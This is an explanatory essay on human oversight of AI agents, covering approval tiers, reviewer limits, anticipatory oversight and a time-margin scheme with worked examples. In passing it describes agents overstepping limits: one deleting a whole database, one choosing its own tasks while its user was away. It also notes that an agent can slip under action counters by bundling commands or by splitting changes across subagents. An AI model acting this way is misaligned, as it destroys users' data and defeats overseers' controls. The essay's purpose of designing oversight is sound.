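Most published proposals for AI agents sort actions by the harm they could do, as Principle 10 of the Singapore Consensus does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Low-risk reading goes ahead under narrow permissions, and software logs it.
- Medium-risk operations need a check by the server.
- External messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments need fresh approval from the owner.

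Under these tiers, the bookkeeper would approve every payment her agent makes. She could do that for 30 payments a day but not for 100 a second, yet both rates fall in the same tier. According to the paper, nobody has worked out how many requests a person should see. Too many lead to approval fatigue, and with too few, the agent may take an irreversible step before she sees a request.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, also want oversight to grow with an action's impact. They recommend confirming irreversible steps one at a time and choosing reversible actions where possible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly concludes from the AI Act that reviewing an irreversible action afterwards isn't enough if the action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

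Fewer approvals don't necessarily mean less work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that somebody still has to define the agent's authority beforehand, validate the results and repair any damage. A firm that counts only the minutes it saves on approvals will underestimate the work of overseeing the agent.

### How many agents, or how many reviews?

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who co-wrote an early book on AI agents, argues for limiting the number of agents. He thinks a human in the loop can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and wants large swarms outlawed. He offers no measurements for the figure, but it is close to the six agents in the earlier fan-out example.

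The number of agents is a poor guide to how much there is to oversee. If ten agents each take ten actions a minute, their overseer has 0.6 seconds to check each action. If a hundred agents each draft one letter a day and each letter takes three minutes to review, one person could review them all in five hours.

A ban on swarms would also have prevented OpenAI from using about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Davenport cites this case because OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had benefited from a researcher's private data. But that is a reason to control what a swarm can access, which a limit on its size doesn't do.

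A limit on reviews seems more useful. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend setting a maximum number of reviews that one person can sustain in a given period, with a separate figure for each level of risk. When requests exceed that number, the organisation has to slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. An agent that doubles its pace also doubles its requests, so it reaches the limit sooner. Reid and colleagues leave each organisation to choose the numbers.

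### Setting limits beforehand and inspecting afterwards

People who can't act during a run can still act before and after it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call the work done beforehand "anticipatory oversight". In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that answers routine messages, schedules meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved each one, she would lose most of the time the agent saves her.

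Before the agent starts, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It contains:

- purposes, including which goals come first
- boundaries on the actions, data and people the agent may involve
- considerations for cases the rules don't settle, such as her duty to supervise students
- escalation triggers, such as high uncertainty, which return a matter to her

Afterwards she reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. Suppose the agent had a good reason for every meeting it declined in a week, but most of the people it turned away were students. Someone watching in real time might have agreed with each refusal and missed the pattern. She could see the pattern in a weekly summary and tell the agent to give students priority.

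This method can't stop a harm that nobody foresaw. Baum and colleagues therefore keep real-time intervention for cases that set off a trigger, and rely partly on sandboxes and monitors to enforce the boundaries. They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. Their account suggests testing for this by changing the agenda and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes with it.

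They also hold that the person who set the agenda must answer for a harm within her role even if she could not have foreseen it, because she had the chance to take precautions. She must explain and justify what she did, but she isn't necessarily to blame. This seems fairer than blaming an operator who had one second to react, and it still leaves someone to explain what happened.

Baum and colleagues consider anticipatory oversight compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, and say that an organisation should postpone a high-risk deployment if the technology can't support such oversight. They may be right about compatibility when it comes to setting limits and detecting anomalies, but under Article 14 someone should also be able to stop the system.

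Engineers have implemented parts of this idea. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a prototype in which software outside the agents enforces a written specification of what they may do. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports a session in which an agent began choosing its own tasks after its user had been away for 30 minutes. The agent's policy allowed it to inspect, report, build tools and do reversible maintenance on the user's computer, but not to make payments, publish or make destructive changes.

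### Proposals that use time directly

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) comes closest to a requirement based on the time margin. After comparing incidents involving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents, it proposes a test in which a firm compares the shortest time an agent has taken to reach a harmful effect with the time people need to receive an alert and stop the agent under a realistic workload, with several runs at once.

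Suppose an agent usually takes an hour to do harm but once did it in 45 seconds. If alerting a person and stopping the agent takes 90 seconds in total, the agent fails the test. Software then has to pause it before any consequential step, because a person would intervene too late.

Raftari proposes that the people responsible for a run sign a record of its targets, tools, duration, budget and stop conditions before it starts, rather than approve every routine action. Raftari also predicts that fixed stop thresholds will shorten the time from detection to containment, compared with leaving the decision to staff. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits what happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff investigated an alert and let the test continue.

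*Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) estimates how long an agent can work before a gradual decline in quality requires a person to step in. This "autonomy time" is roughly the margin between the agent's current quality and the minimum required, divided by the rate at which quality falls. If an agent gets 96% of its work right, the firm needs 90%, and quality falls by half a percentage point a week, somebody has to step in within 12 weeks. The calculation assumes a steady decline, so it doesn't protect against a sudden failure.

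Azevedo also warns that good reviewers can hide an agent's poor performance. In one example, an agent gets about 67% of its outputs right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the finished work is correct. A manager who sees only the 90% might decide that the agent no longer needs review, and accuracy would fall to about 67%. Firms should base any decision to relax checks on the agent's results before correction. Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so firms should check his formulas against their own records.

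Nuclear regulators have the most developed version of a time requirement. The American standard on operators' response times, as quoted by GlobalSpec, requires a plant's design to provide minimum times "to permit credit" for an operator's action, that is, to count on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fire guide, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), advises plants not to rely on a manual action until staff have demonstrated it. If the demonstration fails, the plant can change the action and try again, or use protection that doesn't depend on people, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

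### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below applies the same idea of credit to automated systems in general. It is only an illustration, and no regulator or standards body has adopted it.

| Time margin with someone on duty | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | A human watcher earns no credit. The system needs hard limits, automatic halts and prior approval of its scope. |
| 1 to about 5 | A trained person on watch, a tested stop and a cap on exposure |
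| Above about 5 | Periodic checks, at an interval set by the exposure allowed |
| Any | Irreversible actions wait for approval |

To rate a system, a firm would take these steps:

1. Decide how much harm is acceptable, in money, records or another unit that fits the work.
2. Find the fastest realistic way for the system to do that much harm. The time left after the first sign is the intervention window.
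3. Measure the latency in drills and use one of the slowest results, because with an average the person would be late about half the time.
4. Divide the window by the latency.
5. List the irreversible actions separately.

The last row of the table, taken literally, would end electronic trading, since a firm usually can't reverse a completed trade. The scheme therefore lets a person approve in advance a budget for small irreversible actions. Any single action that could cause more than the acceptable harm still needs its own approval before it is taken.

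The boundary at 5 is a judgement. The budgets recommended in the driving studies imply a margin of about 3, and SPAR-H lowers the expected error rate for a response when people have at least five times as long as they need. Neither figure comes from studies of people overseeing agents, but the American Nuclear Society's working group also had inadequate data and still wrote interim criteria. A system with a margin of 4.9 is hardly more dangerous than one with a margin of 5.1, but any rule with tiers has this problem.

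The choice of acceptable harm is more open to abuse. A firm that doubles the loss it says it can accept also doubles its intervention window, and may move to an easier tier without making anything safer. This matters little if the firm loses only its own money. If customers or the public would bear the harm, a regulator should set or at least approve the acceptable loss.

### Three systems, rated

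The numbers here are invented, except that the trading program loses money at Knight Capital's average rate.

| | Trading program | Coding agent with live data | Letter-drafting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | Can lose $10 million a minute | Changes 10 customer records a minute | Writes 40 drafts an hour |
| Acceptable harm | $1 million | 100 wrong records | 80 wasted drafts |
| Intervention window | 6 seconds | 8 minutes | 2 hours |
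| Intervention latency | 26 seconds | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time margin | 0.2 | 2 | 24 |
| Main requirement | Limits and automatic halts | A trained person on watch | Periodic checks, and approval before sending |

**The trading program.** The latency is 26 seconds: 5 for an alert, 20 for a trader to understand it and press the kill switch, and 1 for the switch to work. Only 6 seconds are available, so she would stop the program 20 seconds too late and earns no credit. Even if she responded instantly, the alert and the switch would use up all 6 seconds.

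The firm could install a circuit breaker that halts the program when it has lost $400,000. If the halt takes half a second, the program could lose another $83,000. The firm would still own the shares it had bought, and their price might keep falling, so it also needs to cap the position. With a cap of $5 million, a further 10% fall would cost $500,000. The total loss would then be about $983,000, just within the limit.

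People approve these limits before trading starts and decide whether the program may restart. An order too large for the limits has to wait for a person to review it. That person should see the order's full value rather than a list of 711 warnings.

**The coding agent.** An agent that changes 10 records a minute takes 10 minutes to get 100 wrong. But the alert in this example sounds only after 20 wrong records, which leaves 8 minutes. The on-call developer receives it within 1 minute, takes 2.5 minutes to understand it and needs 30 seconds to stop the agent. The rating changes considerably if the firm alters the agent or the procedure:

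| Version | Window | Latency | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 |
| Agent works 2.5 times as fast | 3.2 minutes | 4 minutes | 0.8 |
| Developer pauses it before diagnosing | 8 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 5.3 |
| Agent deletes the whole database, as at PocketOS | 9 seconds | 4 minutes | 0.04 |
| Same deletion, but the host keeps the data for 7 days | 7 days | 1 day to notice and restore | 7 |

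The faster version drops to the lowest tier even though the model and the developer are the same, so a firm that turns on a fast mode should have to rate the agent again.

If the developer may pause the agent before she understands the problem, the margin rises above 5. Periodic checks would then be enough in principle, but with a limit of 100 records they would be needed about every eight and a half minutes. The firm would save little compared with keeping someone on watch.

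The deletions partly support the common objection that speed matters less than reversibility, because keeping deleted data for a week improves the time margin far more than a quicker developer could. But the margin already reflects reversibility, since the window stays open until nobody can undo the harm. Speed can also make reversible mistakes hard to reverse in practice. One wrong address takes a minute to correct, but 10,000 would take one person about a month of full-time work. Restoring the database also doesn't make up for the day customers spent without the service.

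The agent's developer could also lower its action count by bundling changes. Chen and colleagues note that one high-level command can replace many small steps and have wider effects. Here, a single command could change all 10,000 addresses. The firm should count changed records instead of commands, and place the counter in the database, where the agent can't avoid it. The limit should also apply to the total number of records changed by all subagents over a period. Otherwise ten subagents could each change 99 records without reaching the limit.

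A mistake in a template could spoil every letter the letter-drafting agent writes, but at 40 drafts an hour, it would take two hours to spoil 80. The reviewer needs five minutes to notice the fault and stop the agent, so checking slightly more often than every two hours is enough. But sending a letter is irreversible, so she approves each one first.

The reviewer's capacity is the main constraint. If a careful review takes 3 minutes, she can approve 20 letters an hour. The agent drafts 40 an hour, so 120 will be unread at the end of a six-hour day. Under the limit that Reid and colleagues propose, the firm would have to halve the agent's pace or hire a second reviewer.

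She also has to catch enough mistakes. Azevedo gives a formula for the smallest share of outputs that a person must review:

share to review = (required accuracy − agent's accuracy) ÷ (agent's error rate × reviewer's catch rate)

Suppose 98% of the drafts are correct, the firm wants 99.5% of the letters it sends to be correct, and the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes. She has to review 0.015 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8), or about 94% of the drafts. If she catches only 70%, the required share rises to 107%, so reviewing every draft once would not be enough, and the firm would have to improve the agent or the review.

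### What a firm would have to demonstrate

To claim a time margin, a firm would have to time people using its written procedure and stop button, not just have them in place.

The firm should run unannounced drills in stopping its agents on every shift it counts as supervised. Under the nuclear guide's staffing rules, anyone a plant relies on for manual actions during a fire can't also be fighting that fire, so a developer who is presenting at a meeting shouldn't count as being on watch. The guide also describes preventive actions, which staff take as soon as they confirm a fire, without further diagnosis. Pausing an agent at the first serious alert is much like this.

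A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff will reliably stop the agent in time. If they succeed in 20 drills out of 20, their failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show a rate below 5%, they would need 59 successes in a row. Railways test the alerter before a train leaves its first terminal by letting the timer run out and confirming that the brakes come on. A firm could easily test an automatic halt this way every day, and keep the more disruptive drills for testing staff.

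Raftari suggests that a firm that plants errors among the real requests should record how long the reviewer takes as well as how many of the errors she rejects. Reid and colleagues would have reviewers judge past cases with plenty of time, then measure how many of the same kinds of error people catch under a normal workload.

If reviewers catch 90% of errors when they have plenty of time and 50% during ordinary work, the firm should reduce their workload. If they catch 50% in both cases, they probably need better information or training. The sample has to be reasonably large, because a reviewer who catches 8 errors out of 10 could have a true catch rate from 44% to 97%. Reviewers should also see harmless requests that look suspicious, so that refusing everything doesn't earn a good score.

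Reid and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct, from a finished piece of work, what happened and where someone could have intervened. The time this takes directly measures how long people need to understand the agent, which a stop drill can miss if staff press the button on reflex.

The firm also has to show that the agent defaults to something safe when nobody answers. The timer that triggers this default should run outside the agent, because *AgentTime* (2026), a test of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, reports that they fall far short. If the agent has to reach a safe point before it stops, the time this takes should count toward the latency.

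If false alarms stop an agent five times in an eight-hour day, for ten minutes each time, the agent loses about a tenth of its working time. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes pausing only the steps that depend on the blocked action, which would reduce this loss.

Pausing an agent can also hurt someone. Gaube and colleagues include the harm from a mistaken intervention among the factors that determine whether intervening is feasible. If an agent schedules ambulances, halting it might be more dangerous than letting it make a few poor choices. Its safe default could be to hand over to a simpler program or a human dispatcher, and the firm would have to test that handover as carefully as the stop.

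### When defenders need speed

Attackers have no reason to follow these tiers. If a company's defensive agent has to wait for approval while an attacker's agent copies files, the delay helps the attacker. The company should therefore estimate the harm from acting too late as well as the harm from acting wrongly.

Much defensive work can be fast without being dangerous. Hugging Face's model took hours instead of days to read the log of the break-in, and reading a log changes nothing. An agent could also suspend a login or disconnect a computer within seconds, under limits that people approved beforehand. If these blocks end after 15 minutes unless a person renews them, a mistake causes only a short interruption, and each renewal serves as a human check. The agent should still wait for a person's approval before deleting data or breaking into the attacker's computer.

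Missile defence doesn't fit this compromise, because nobody can take back a shot and waiting may get the crew killed. It would need an exception from the rule on irreversible actions. When the operator has too little time to recognise a friendly aircraft, the scheme would give her no credit for watching. Safety would then depend on the limits commanders set in advance on where, when and at what the weapon may fire, and on whether those limits suit the aircraft flying nearby, as Patriot's failed to do in 2003.
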